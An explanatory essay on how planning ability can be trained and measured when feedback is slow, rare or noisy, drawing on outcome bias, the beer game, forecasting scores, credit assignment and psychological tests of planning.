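# How to train and measure planning ability where feedback is slow, rare or unreliable

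## What is planning ability, and what makes a feedback loop poor?

Planning is deciding, before acting, which steps to take towards a goal. People plan errands, careers and military campaigns, and AI systems now plan software projects and experiments. Much of what psychologists and computer scientists know about planning ability comes from puzzles and board games, where a bad plan fails quickly and visibly. For many important plans, feedback is slower and harder to interpret. A government that reforms its pensions, or a laboratory that commits to a line of research, may wait years for a result, and even then may not be able to tell how much of it came from the plan. We don't yet know whether people and machines can get better at planning under these conditions, or how to tell if they have.

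Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Cognitive Processes in Planning*, defined planning as "the predetermination of a course of action aimed at achieving a goal". They distinguished it from a second stage, control, in which someone monitors the plan and guides it to completion. Because planning comes first, the planner can't test the parts of a plan before assembling it, so every plan relies on assumptions. In their example, a parent goes out on errands and leaves dinner to an adolescent, a plan that works only if the child can cook. A plan is therefore a set of intended steps towards a goal, made before acting, together with the assumptions on which those steps depend. The definition includes the assumptions because they are often the part of a plan that fails. According to Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth, the original Social Security legislation in the United States was a reasonable approach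 to economic security, but population growth and persistent inflation later undermined it.

Suppose a medical research group has money for three years and can afford only one of two programmes. Programme A would develop a blood test that finds a certain disease early. Programme B would look for a drug that slows the disease. After three years the group will see a single outcome, that of the programme it chose, and it will never see how the other would have gone. Its plan for programme A has steps (recruit patients, store their blood, compare it with the blood of healthy people) and assumptions (the disease leaves a trace in the blood before symptoms appear, and the hospitals will keep sending patients).

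### What a good result mixes together

If the group picks programme A and ends up with a working test, it may have chosen its steps well. It may also have carried out a mediocre plan with great care, known the disease so thoroughly that almost any plan would have worked, or been lucky. Planning ability, strictly defined, is only the ability to choose steps, and the result alone does not distinguish it from careful execution, knowledge or luck.

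Poor execution, meaning mistakes in carrying out a plan rather than in choosing its steps, can make a long task fail even when the plan is sound. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, isolated execution in large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers. Each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The words supplied the plan and the dictionary supplied the knowledge, so the task tested only execution. All but the two smallest models got the first step right nearly every time. But when the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, kept the total correct through the fifteenth turn in fewer than half of its runs. Models that reason before they answer did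 far better, and GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps.

Two agents with the same plan can look like very different planners even if their success rates per step differ by less than one percentage point. If every step succeeds with the same probability *p*, independently of the others, and no error can be repaired, the chance of a flawless run falls to one half after about ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps. That is 69 steps for *p* = 0.99 and 693 for *p* = 0.999. If anything, the formula overstates how well models without reasoning perform, since Sinha and colleagues found that these models made more mistakes when their own earlier mistakes were in their context. They argue that other researchers had mistaken such failures for an inability to reason or plan.

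Planning ability is hard to measure separately from knowledge. A scientist designing an experiment relies on hypotheses about the subject, the usual methods of the field and knowledge of which equipment is available, and nobody can plan a search for a new drug without knowing something about drugs. An examiner can at best hold knowledge constant, by supplying the facts or by comparing planners who know the same things.

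Luck can also make feedback misleading, because people judge a decision partly by how it turned out. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate a physician's decision to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy by five years, but it kills 8% of those who have it. The students were told to judge the thinking behind the decision, on a scale from −3 to 3. Their average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician had known the same things in both versions. The sample was small, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people and found a larger effect. The effect appeared even among participants who had said that outcomes should not count.

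Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes can help in judging decisions. A bad result is fair evidence against a decision when the judge does not know what the decision maker knew. Results across a series of similar decisions are also informative, much as drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck shows how many are red. The research group has only one result, so it can learn little this way.

### How feedback goes wrong

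In a feedback loop, the result of an action gets back to whoever took it and can change what they do next. Feedback is poor when it is late, rare, noisy or uninformative, or when it doesn't show what another plan would have achieved. A commenter on Raymond Arnold's essay *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* (2023), which proposes a training programme for thinking, sorted feedback loops by speed, noise and richness. An archer sees the arrow land within a second or two. A high-frequency trader gets results just as fast, but they are mostly noise. Someone who forecasts world events may wait months and then receive only a few bits of information (one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely).

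Delay and rarity are easy to confuse. A forester who plants new plots every spring waits decades for the first result but then gets one every year. Someone who leads three-year research programmes waits much less for each result but sees perhaps ten in a career. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, cite an estimate that a chess master needs 10,000 hours of practice, and ten results don't provide anything comparable. Delay also makes results harder to learn from, because by the time they arrive, the team has changed and nobody quite remembers why it chose as it did.

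One noisy result is weak evidence of how good a plan was. If well-planned programmes succeed 60% of the time and badly planned ones 40%, an observer who is 50% confident that a plan is good should become only 60% confident after learning that the programme succeeded. Luck averages out only over many attempts. Knowing only whether a programme succeeded or failed also doesn't show which of the plan's assumptions held.

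Feedback is also poor when people never see the results of the options they rejected. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) describes a personnel manager who hires only applicants with high test scores. The manager never sees how the others would have performed, and so can't learn from experience whether the test picks the better applicants. The research group has the same problem with programme B. Founders of companies also learn from a filtered sample, because failed entrepreneurs drop out of sight, which makes success look likelier than it is. A weather forecaster gets much better feedback, because the forecast doesn't affect the weather and one day's weather is enough to score every forecast that anyone might have made.

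Feedback can also be plentiful but misleading. Hogarth and colleagues retell the story of an early twentieth-century New York physician who was famous for spotting typhoid before the symptoms showed. The physician felt patients' tongues with hands that carried the disease from one patient to the next, so every prediction came true. Hogarth and colleagues call an environment "wicked" when what people can learn from it doesn't match the cases they must later judge, and "kind" when the two match closely.

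Finally, the actor may be able to improve the signal without getting closer to the goal. The group's funder, unwilling to wait three years, might count recruited patients or published papers every quarter. These counts are proxy measures, which are available now and stand in for the outcome one cares about. They provide feedback sooner, but a group that knows about them can raise them by recruiting the easiest patients and splitting its findings into more papers.

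The table places five activities on these dimensions. The placements are rough, and people in each field would dispute some of them.

| | Chess | Weather forecasting | Founding a company | Public policy | AI alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Minutes to hours | Hours to days | Years | Years to decades | Years, end date unknown |
| Number of results | Thousands | Thousands | A few per founder | A few per career | Many on current systems, none on the final case |
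| Noise | Low | Moderate | High | High | High, with no agreed measure of progress |
| Information per result | High: a record of every move | Low: rain or no rain | Low at the end, more along the way | Low and open to dispute | Open to dispute |
| View of the path not taken | Good: players can replay the position | Full | Almost none | Little, without a trial | Almost none |
| Further attempts | Always | Always | Sometimes | Seldom | Perhaps none |
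| Ease of gaming | Low | Low, if the scoring is sound | High: user counts | High: official targets | High: choice of problems that show quick progress |

Feedback is worst in AI alignment research, which tries to make advanced AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Arnold counts research on catastrophic risks of this kind among the fields with the worst feedback loops. The most respected alignment researchers still disagree about which parts are hard and what counts as progress, and success may depend on getting something right the first time it happens. Experiments on current systems give quick results, but people disagree about how much these apply to later systems. Another commenter argued that there is a more basic problem, because a feedback loop requires a target and a way to check how far away it is, and a young science may have neither.

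Skill and feedback can vary between tasks within a profession, so the columns shouldn't be read as verdicts on whole professions. Kahneman and Klein report that weather forecasters do better at predicting temperature and rain than hail. Finance professionals and intelligence analysts may get ample feedback on short-term judgements, while the feedback on their long-term failures is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". The confidence they earn from short-term judgements can then carry over to long-term ones. A founder learns within minutes whether a sales call went well, but only after years whether the company was worth starting.

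### Reward, policy and credit

In reinforcement learning, engineers train a system by trial and error to choose actions that earn more reward. The reward is a number that scores what happened, such as 1 for a won game and 0 for a lost one. The system's policy is its rule for choosing an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, in each situation. Training adjusts the policy so that actions that led to high reward become more likely.

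The training method has to work out which earlier decisions caused a later result, a problem called credit assignment. This gets harder as the horizon grows, meaning the number of steps, or the time, between a decision and the result used to judge it. Suppose the research group hired a statistician in month four, changed how it stored blood in month nine and gave up on one promising marker in month fourteen. In month thirty-six the test works. A single reward of 1 is the only feedback on all three decisions and several hundred smaller ones, some of which probably did harm. A method that credits them all will reinforce the mistakes too, and it would need many more programmes to tell the helpful decisions from the harmful ones.

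### Measuring a planner

Any test of planning ability has to be both reliable and valid. Reliability is how far repeated measurements, or different judges, agree. Validity is how far a test measures what it is meant to measure. For example, the number of pages in a research plan is a perfectly reliable measure, because everyone who counts them correctly gets the same number, but it has almost no validity as a measure of planning ability.

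Expert judgement can fall short on both. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg in which 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality-test profiles. Goldberg fitted a simple statistical model to each clinician's own judgements, and on new cases the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. The likely reason is that the clinicians were inconsistent and the models were not. For validity there is Kahneman's own early job of assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. The assessors felt that they had come to know each candidate, and the training school's figures indicated that their assessments predicted next to nothing. (Kahneman and Klein also use "validity" for something else, the degree to which an environment offers dependable cues.)

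When a planner attaches probabilities to the assumptions of a plan, a third property comes within reach. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen: of all the things to which someone gives a 70% chance, about 70% should occur. The usual yardstick for probability forecasts goes back to a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. In its common modern form, the Brier score is the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1, and lower is better. If the group gives programme A a 70% chance of producing a working test, its score on that forecast will be one of these:

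- the test works: (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09
- the test does not work: (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49

Always answering 50% earns 0.25 whatever happens.

Brier wanted his score to give forecasters no reason for "playing the system", and simple algebra shows why it works. If the true probability is *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which rearranges to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term is luck, which no skill can remove. Forecasters control only the first term, which is zero if they state what they believe and their belief is right.

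Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. In Brier's example of ten forecasts, it rained three times, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella. That forecaster would have scored 0.21 in the modern form, while the actual forecasts, which distinguished wet occasions from dry ones, scored better, at about 0.10. (Brier's own figures are twice as large because the original formula counts rain and no rain separately.) The score also measures forecasts, not plans. A group could be right that programme A had a 70% chance of success and still have chosen badly, if programme B had a 90% chance of achieving something more valuable.

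### Why training and measurement are one problem

A professor marking research proposals or an engineer training a model can reward good plans only if they can tell them from bad ones. *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* (Wei, 2025) starts from tasks that are much easier to check than to solve, such as a sudoku. A Chinese commentary, *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉* (NOTA6, 2026), summarises the law as follows: the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how checkable the task is. "Proportional" is figurative, since checkability has no unit. The best tasks have an objective answer, and answers can be checked in seconds, many at a time, with little noise, and graded rather than just passed or failed. A three-year research programme has almost none of these properties.

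Preparation can make a task easier to check, as when a teacher writes the answer key before the exam. For plans, the nearest equivalent is a rubric, a list of criteria written in advance for grading work. A rubric yields a score in minutes, but the score can be biased. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of 1,547 papers related to AI agents on long tasks, warns that the signals used to train such agents and the signals used to evaluate them may share the same bias. If a rubric favours plans that list many risks, training against it will produce plans that list many risks, and these will score higher on a test with a similar rubric even if the planning is no better.

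Even if planners train on quick tasks in the hope that the skill will transfer to slow ones, someone still has to measure their planning on the slow tasks to find out whether it has. Transfer is improvement on one kind of task caused by practice on another.

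## Why is it hard to learn planning from results alone?

To learn planning from results, someone has to notice that one way of planning succeeds more often than another. Suppose one planner succeeds in 30% of projects and a weaker one in 20%. In most fields a gap of that size would matter a great deal, since the better planner has three successes for every two of the weaker one's. But to detect it, a statistician who accepts the usual risks of error needs about 290 finished projects from each planner:

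*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

Using 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% if the two planners are equally good. Using 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real, known as 80% power. The two products in the middle measure how much luck affects a single result. The gap is squared, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of projects needed.

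Doing 290 projects one after another, at three years each, would take 870 years. A planner finishes ten in a thirty-year career. After ten projects each, the better planner has more successes about 60% of the time, the same number 18% of the time and fewer 22% of the time, in which case promoting the planner with more successes means promoting the weaker one.

Planners who are trying to improve also need many results to tell whether a change has helped. Someone whose new habit raises their success rate from 20% to 30% would need about 290 projects before the change and 290 after it to be reasonably sure that it had helped. A jump from 20% to 50% is easier to detect, but still takes about 36 projects before and 36 after. At three years per project, each set of 36 would take one person more than a century. Organisations can collect results faster because they run many projects at once. A funder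 that starts 100 three-year programmes every year, and randomly assigns each to one of two planning methods, would have 290 results per method after about eight years. It would then know which method worked better on average, but not which programme leaders planned well.

### One result for twenty steps

Most plans also have many steps, and mistakes in choosing the steps compound just as mistakes in carrying them out do. If a plan needs twenty steps and each has an independent 90% chance of working, the plan succeeds about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), so a planner who gets nine in ten decisions right will mostly see failures on such plans.

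Those failures are hard to learn from. Before the project, each step had a 10% chance of being wrong. If the planner sees only that the project failed, that chance rises to 0.1/0.878, or 11.4%. The planner has reason to suspect every step slightly more than before, but all of them equally.

Trial and error on single steps is impractical at this rate. Making one step always work raises the plan's chance of success from 12.2% to 13.5%, and by the formula above, detecting that difference would take about 9,600 projects with the old step and as many with the new one. Raising all twenty steps to 95% reliability increases the plan's chance of success to 36%, which is detectable after about 47 projects with each version of the plan. But no one could tell from these results which of the twenty changes had been worth making.

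Results are easier to learn from when a project leaves evidence of what went wrong. If a freezer breaks and ruins the blood samples, the research group can find the faulty step without statistics and may be able to repair the damage. A poor choice among reasonable options leaves less evidence, so the group may never find out that another marker would have worked better than the one it studied. Engineers who train AI systems have algorithms for working out which decisions led to a result, a problem called credit assignment, but those algorithms usually use far more attempts than a person gets in a lifetime.

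### When more results would not help

Running more projects averages out luck but doesn't remove bias. A personnel manager who hires only applicants with high test scores could hire ten thousand of them and still not find out how the rejected ones would have done. Robin Hogarth called learning environments with this kind of feedback "wicked". Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) describes his distinction in terms of feedback, which is accurate and reliable in a kind domain and absent or biased in a wicked one. The later definition is broader and depends on whether the cases people learn from match the cases they must judge. By that definition, dozens of six-month projects can be a wicked environment for learning long-range planning even if their results are accurate and prompt, because they may teach habits that fail on a ten-year project.

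Kahneman and Klein arrived at similar conditions from opposite directions. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, and Klein had studied how fire commanders make good decisions without comparing options. They expected to disagree about when to trust an expert's intuition, and found that they mostly didn't. They settled on two conditions:

- The environment is regular enough, meaning that there are stable links between cues people could pick up and what happens next.
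- People have had an adequate chance to learn those links, through long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some of them could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Traders who pick individual stocks fail the regularity condition. If public information reliably predicted a stock's price, the price would already reflect it, so decades of practice give them nothing to learn. A regular environment can still involve chance. Poker is regular because good bets pay off over many hands, even though any one of them may lose.

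Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus since the 1990s that people can become expert decision makers, but only under conditions that can be specified. A 1992 review by James Shanteau, which Kahneman and Klein summarise, found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and chess masters, but poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts.

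The medical research group probably meets the regularity condition in part, since diseases do follow patterns, but it gets far too little practice. Good planning is still possible. Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, which they understand as recognising a situation from memory, and a planner with no trustworthy intuition can still reason, calculate or look up how similar projects went. A statistical formula like those that beat Goldberg's clinicians could also help, but building one requires many similar cases and a measurable outcome, and few long-range planners have either.

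### The beer game

People can also misread results that arrive every week. The best-known demonstration is the Beer Distribution Game, a board game MIT developed to teach management students. Sterman (1987) turned it into an experiment in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, and researchers now also give the game to language models.

Four players form a supply chain of retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week every player receives the beer that has arrived, fills the incoming order as far as stock allows, and decides how much to order from the next player up the chain or, at the factory, how much to brew. Order slips and beer both take time to travel, so an order takes at least three or four weeks to arrive, and longer if the supplier has run out. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and each case that a player owes but can't deliver costs $1.00 a week. Everyone puts a dollar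 into a pot, and the team with the lowest total cost wins it. Players may not talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

The game starts in balance, with 12 cases in each player's stock and four cases a week moving down the chain. The only change comes in week 5, when customers start buying eight cases a week. They keep buying eight until the game ends at about week 36.

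Sterman analysed 11 games with 44 players, who ranged from undergraduates to senior executives. In a typical game, stocks ran out and players ordered more and more beer, which then arrived and caused a glut. The average factory's orders peaked at 32 cases a week, although customers never bought more than eight. The average team's costs came to $2,028. The game is too complex for Sterman to have calculated the true optimum, but a simple ordering rule that used only the information players had would have cost $204. The rule benefited from some hindsight, because Sterman chose the settings that worked best for this pattern of demand, but hindsight alone is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference. The players' true average was probably even higher, because Sterman had to discard games with bookkeeping errors, which tended to have the highest costs.

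To find out what had gone wrong, Sterman fitted a formula to each player's orders:

orders = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × beer on order)

α is the share of any shortfall that a player tries to make up each week, and β is the share of the beer already on order that the player takes into account. The best value of β was 1, but the players averaged 0.34, and only five of the 44 counted more than two-thirds of the beer on order. Sterman compares ignoring beer on order to a hungry diner ordering another dinner every time the waiter passes, until the first one arrives. One factory player ignored the beer on order and tried to make up 65% of the shortfall every week. That player's orders peaked at 50 cases a week, and the factory's stock reached 69 cases while its customer was ordering about five a week. Another factory player, who counted everything on order, damped the swings in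 the distributor's orders.

Sterman calls such errors "misperceptions of feedback", where "feedback" includes both the results that reach players and the ways their past decisions change the conditions they face later. After the game, Sterman asked the players to sketch what customers had bought. Most drew a wave that rose to between 12 and 40 cases a week and then collapsed, and some refused to believe the real figures. The players blamed the customers for swings they had produced themselves. Many thought they would have done better with more accurate demand forecasts, but these would not have helped a player who forgot the beer already on order.

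A later experiment supports Sterman on this point. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, told all the players in a similar game how demand was distributed, and orders still swung more widely further up the supply chain. The beer game players received new, accurate figures every week, yet most of them drew the wrong lesson from their results.

### Changing the delay

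Every round of the beer game has delays, so the game alone doesn't show how much of the players' poor performance the delays cause. Experiments that vary the delay have given mixed results. In *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks*, Diehl (1989) had people manage a simulated stock while their decisions also affected the disturbances they faced. People performed worse when that link was stronger, but Diehl could not show that lengthening the delay in the link had any effect. Diehl and Sterman (1995) varied both factors again in *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making*. In *Learning from Experience with Delayed Feedback*, Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman cite that experiment and work by the psychologist Berndt Brehmer as evidence that delays make decisions worse.

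Özgün and Barlas (2011), in *Analysis of the effects of different complexity factors*, also report that many earlier researchers found delay harmful. In their own game, players set the price and advertising of a lotion over 40 weeks. In some versions, these choices took two to eleven weeks to affect sales. Players scored worse with a delay than without one, but scores improved as the delay got longer. Only eight people played the versions with delays, so that last result may well be due to chance.

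*Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance* reports a larger and more direct test of what people learn. In it, 249 people ran a simulated service company for four rounds of 24 quarters each, setting pay and the way work was organised. They could make money by keeping labour cheap, or make 50% more by investing in skilled staff, which cost money first and paid off later. After the practice rounds they chose a final strategy. Those who had trained with long delays ended up closer to the cheap-labour strategy, and their companies earned less. Random noise in the results lowered performance only when delays were short. But delay, noise and the participants' backgrounds together accounted for only 7% of the variation in how well the chosen strategies performed. *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies* (Rahmandad and Gary, 2020) found the same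 shift towards quick returns among experienced managers.

Computer simulation suggests that learning from results is hard partly because people can misjudge how long their actions take to have an effect. *Effects of Feedback Delay on Learning* (Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman, 2009) modelled a decision maker who divides resources among activities that bring benefits after different delays. For instance, a plant manager might divide workers' time between production, which brings benefits at once, maintenance, which takes longer, and improving the process, which takes longest. The simulated managers used four learning rules, ranging from repeating whatever had worked to running regressions on all past data. With all four rules, they found the best division when there was no delay or when they knew its length. When they misjudged the length, they learned much more slowly, and many either kept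 changing the division without settling or settled on a poor one. In the earlier version of the work, they could even come to believe that the poor division was the best available.

If people learn in a similar way, much of the harm from delay comes from crediting a result to the wrong decision. The simulation grew out of fieldwork in a manufacturing company, where Repenning and Sterman had seen managers do this. When output was short, managers pressed workers to produce more and spend less time on maintenance. Output rose at once and the breakdowns came later, so the managers concluded that pressure worked. Knowing the delay would help such a manager, but it wouldn't give the research group more results, whereas the simulated managers could keep adjusting and observing for as long as they needed.

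### Does repetition help?

Practicing a simulation does improve performance, at least on that simulation. Fu and Gonzalez, at Carnegie Mellon University, had people play the beer game repeatedly and found that they improved significantly, despite earlier claims that people might be unable to learn such tasks at all.

What they learn is harder to establish. In *Boom, bust, and failures to learn in experimental markets*, Paich and Sterman (1992) had 122 students, mostly MBA students, run a simulated company with a new product. They set the product's price and the company's production capacity every quarter for ten simulated years. Sales grew by word of mouth until most potential customers had bought the product, then fell, often leaving the company with factories it no longer needed. Each student was to play five times, in markets that differed in the strength of word of mouth and in how soon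 customers needed a replacement.

Paich and Sterman reasoned that students could improve either by remembering surface facts, such as how high demand had climbed last time, or by understanding why markets boom and collapse. Students who understood this should have improved most in the markets with the sharpest booms and busts. Average scores rose, but sharp booms and busts hurt scores as much in later games as in earlier ones. The students seem to have learned the game without learning much about the dynamics behind it, and the surface facts would be little use with a different product. They also had far better conditions for learning than most planners do, since they could play through a decade and start again within days.

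### Confidence without accuracy

Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth argued in 1978 that experience can raise people's confidence in their judgement without making it more accurate. For example, a foundation director might fund 20 of 200 proposals every year, choosing no better than a lottery would. If half of all the proposals would succeed with funding, about ten of the chosen projects succeed each year, and after a decade the director can look back on about a hundred successes. The director never sees that half of the rejected proposals would also have succeeded. The foundation's money may also be the reason some projects succeed, which makes the director's choices look even wiser.

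Kahneman and Klein, citing Einhorn and Hogarth, note that people's confidence often depends on how consistent their information is rather than on how good it is. A plan with a coherent story can therefore feel right even when the evidence for it is weak. Accurate feedback doesn't always correct this. Kahneman still felt sure of his judgment of each new officer candidate after seeing the training school's figures.

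In the experiments by Rahmandad and Gary, delay and uncertainty made people more likely to stick with the strategies they initially believed in. Managers trusted their prior beliefs more than other participants did, and when those beliefs didn't fit the simulated company, the managers did worse than people without their experience.

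## How is planning ability tested in people?

A whole career rarely produces enough results to tell good planners from lucky ones, so psychologists test planning with tasks that take minutes or hours. The narrowest of these tests come from clinics, which use them to check whether illness or injury has damaged a patient's ability to plan.

### Pegs, balls and a map of a zoo

The Tower of London uses three coloured balls on three pegs of different heights. The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice adapted it from a puzzle called the Tower of Hanoi. The examiner shows a target arrangement, and the person has to reach it within a set number of moves, working out the sequence mentally. The version in *The role of cognitive flexibility on higher level executive functions* has 16 problems, each worth zero to three points depending on how many attempts the person needs, so the top score is 48. Many examiners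 also time how long people think before their first move.

The test's reliability depends on the version and on what the examiner measures. *Assessing Planning Ability Across the Adult Life Span* (2019) reports reliabilities above 0.70 (1 means perfect agreement) for a computer version from Freiburg, in 7,703 people aged 40 to 80. But *Epidemiology of body dysmorphic disorder among adolescents* cites a study in which people's scores on different problems agreed much less, at 0.33 to 0.60. In *Reliability and validity of the UK Biobank cognitive tests*, people took a similar tower test twice, and their two scores correlated at only 0.43. Thinking time is a popular measure, but it is less repeatable than accuracy, as Schumacher, Rahm and colleagues (2025) point out in *A novel index to measure pre‐planning in the Tower of London task*. They propose using thinking time as a share of total time,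 which was more stable in 179 healthy people.

A clinician can use the Freiburg norms to see whether a 70-year-old plans worse than others of the same age, sex and schooling. It is much less clear that the test measures a general ability to plan. If it did, its scores should correlate strongly with those on the Tower of Hanoi, the test it was adapted from, but *Neuropsychological assessment of aggressive offenders* cites a correlation of just 0.37. Measurement error can't easily explain a figure that low, because two tests of the same ability should correlate at about 0.70 even if each has a reliability of only 0.70.

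The Zoo Map test, part of a battery for people who have trouble organising their own behaviour, is closer to everyday life. As *The impact of perceptual complexity on road crossing decisions* describes it, the person plans a route on a map of a zoo from the entrance to a picnic, visiting certain places on the way and obeying rules about which paths they may reuse. They choose the order of the visits in the first trial, but the instructions give the order in the second, so most of the planning is already done. Scores run from zero to four, and people lose points for breaking rules or taking too long. A patient who fails the first trial but passes the second probably has trouble making a plan rather than carrying one out.

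*Executive function does not predict coping with symptoms in stable patients* gives a retest reliability of 0.85 for the Dutch version of the battery. It also reports that tests of this kind did not predict how well people with schizophrenia coped with their symptoms. In *A Novel Ecological Approach Reveals Early Executive Function Impairments in Huntington's Disease*, patients in the early stages scored lower on the Zoo Map than healthy people, but gene carriers who had not yet developed symptoms scored about the same as the healthy group. A scale with five possible scores may be enough to detect damage, but it leaves little room to distinguish a competent planner from an excellent one.

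### Running a town, a factory and a handball team

Dietrich Dörner, a German psychologist, thought that puzzles left out much of what makes real problems hard. Around 1980, he and his colleagues asked 48 people to serve, one at a time, as mayor of Lohhausen, a simulated town with more than 2,000 linked variables. Each mayor governed for ten simulated years, with wide powers over taxes, housing and the town's watch factory. The researchers judged them by measures such as the town's finances, unemployment and residents' satisfaction. Scores on intelligence tests barely predicted how well people governed.

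Some psychologists took this as a sign of an ability that intelligence tests don't measure. But each mayor governed only once, so nobody knew how much the scores would have changed on a second attempt. If the scores were mostly luck, they couldn't have correlated strongly with anything, including intelligence.

Lohhausen helped found the field psychologists call complex problem solving. *Analysing Complex Problem-Solving Strategies from a Cognitive Perspective* defines a complex problem as a task that changes over time or in response to what the person does, and that requires the person to discover some of its rules by exploring. The beer game fits this definition too. In the Tailorshop, a smaller and more popular simulation than Lohhausen, people run a shirt factory for twelve simulated months. They buy material, hire workers and set wages and prices, and their score is usually the company's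 value at the end.

In *Impact of Cognitive Abilities and Prior Knowledge on Complex Problem Solving Performance*, Süß and Kretzschmar (2018) had 137 students run the factory. Students did better if they were good at reasoning, especially with numbers, and if they knew more about how such a business works. Süß and Kretzschmar concluded that there was too little evidence to call complex problem solving a separate ability.

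MicroDYN, now the most common test in the field, replaces one large simulation with several tiny ones. In one, the person coaches a handball team and can vary three kinds of training, which affect the players' motivation, throwing power and exhaustion. Each effect follows a simple equation; for example, motivation might rise by two points for every unit of the first kind of training. The person first experiments and draws a diagram of what affects what, then tries to bring the team to given target values. Schoppek and Fischer (2015) report in *Complex problem solving* that each simulation takes about five minutes. They accept that the test is reliable but describe its validity as controversial. The problem-solving test in the 2012 round of PISA, the international survey of 15-year-olds' skills, included similar tasks.

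Matthias Stadler and colleagues (2015), in *Complex Problem Solving and Intelligence*, pooled 47 studies with 13,740 participants and found an average correlation of 0.43 between complex problem solving and intelligence. The correlation was higher, at almost 0.6, for tests made of many small systems, like MicroDYN. That fits the suspicion about Lohhausen, since a more reliable test can correlate more strongly with intelligence. But even a correlation of 0.6 accounts for only 36% of the variation in scores, so the tests may also measure a separate ability. Some of the remaining variation is error, and researchers disagree about whether any of the rest matters.

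The main evidence that these tests measure something beyond reasoning ability comes from schools. *A longitudinal study of higher-order thinking skills* cites research in which a combined score from three problem-solving tests helped to predict school grades even after taking reasoning ability into account. Samuel Greiff and colleagues argued in 2015 that sets of small systems were a more valid measure than the Tailorshop. Researchers who had helped to develop both kinds of test objected in *When Less Is Less*. They found the statistics unconvincing. They also doubted that such simple systems could measure something as broad as complex problem solving when the evidence for their validity was mostly correlations with grades. Greiff's team replied in *Sometimes More is Too Much* (Greiff, Stadler and colleagues, 2017), but researchers still disagreed in 2018, according to *Complex Problem Solving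 Beyond the Psychometric Approach* (Schoppek, Kluge and colleagues, 2018).

The critics' argument is stronger for long-range planning. Pupils get marks every few weeks, so a test's success in predicting grades is weak evidence that it measures the ability to plan a three-year programme. MicroDYN also removes most of what makes such a programme difficult. The coach can change one kind of training, see the effect at once and try again, with no budget to exhaust and no players who quit. The Tailorshop keeps more of these difficulties, but like Lohhausen it gives one noisy score per run.

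### Agreeing with experts

Employers often use situational judgement tests, in which candidates read about a problem at work and indicate what they would do. A test for leaders of medical research might describe a programme that, after six months, is recruiting patients at half the planned rate. Candidates rate several responses from 1 to 7, such as adding a hospital, loosening the entry criteria or cutting the number of patients. They score higher the closer their ratings are to those experts have already given the same responses.

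Situational judgement tests somewhat predict performance in ordinary jobs. Michael McDaniel and colleagues (2007), in *Situational Judgment Tests, Response Instructions, and Validity*, pooled many studies and estimated a correlation of 0.26 between test scores and job performance. The tests vary in reliability, partly because a single test often mixes tact, job knowledge and judgement.

The scoring assumes that the experts are right, which is reasonable if they have had quick and clear feedback. Otherwise, the test may reward candidates for sharing the experts' mistakes. Kahneman's fellow assessors in the Israeli army could have written a scoring key for judging officer candidates, and people who learned to match it would have made almost worthless predictions. Checking whether the experts agreed would not have revealed the problem, because people with the same training can make the same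 errors. Asking experts to rate a candidate's written plan carries the same risk.

In *Rationality Research Report*, Raymond Arnold considers a way around this that uses experts from fields where feedback is good. Experts in several fields with well-established standards would describe real situations and ask readers what they would do and what would happen next. The experts would also list the principles they follow. Newcomers would try to answer by general reasoning, and over many fields might learn which of their intuitions hold up outside the field where they acquired them. Arnold admits that this would take a very long time and might not work. Even if it did, a good score on questions from chemistry and engineering would be only indirect evidence about someone's judgement in a field with no reliable experts.

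### Worlds that can be replayed

The medical research group will never see what programme B would have achieved. Intelligence agencies have the same difficulty when they review their failures. Analysts may conclude that double-checking their assumptions would have prevented a mistake, but they can't test this. Quartz's *How individuals and companies can get better at making decisions* gives an example from public health. In February 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was confident that it could repair its faulty COVID-19 test, and we can't know how many lives officials would have saved by switching to an alternative sooner.

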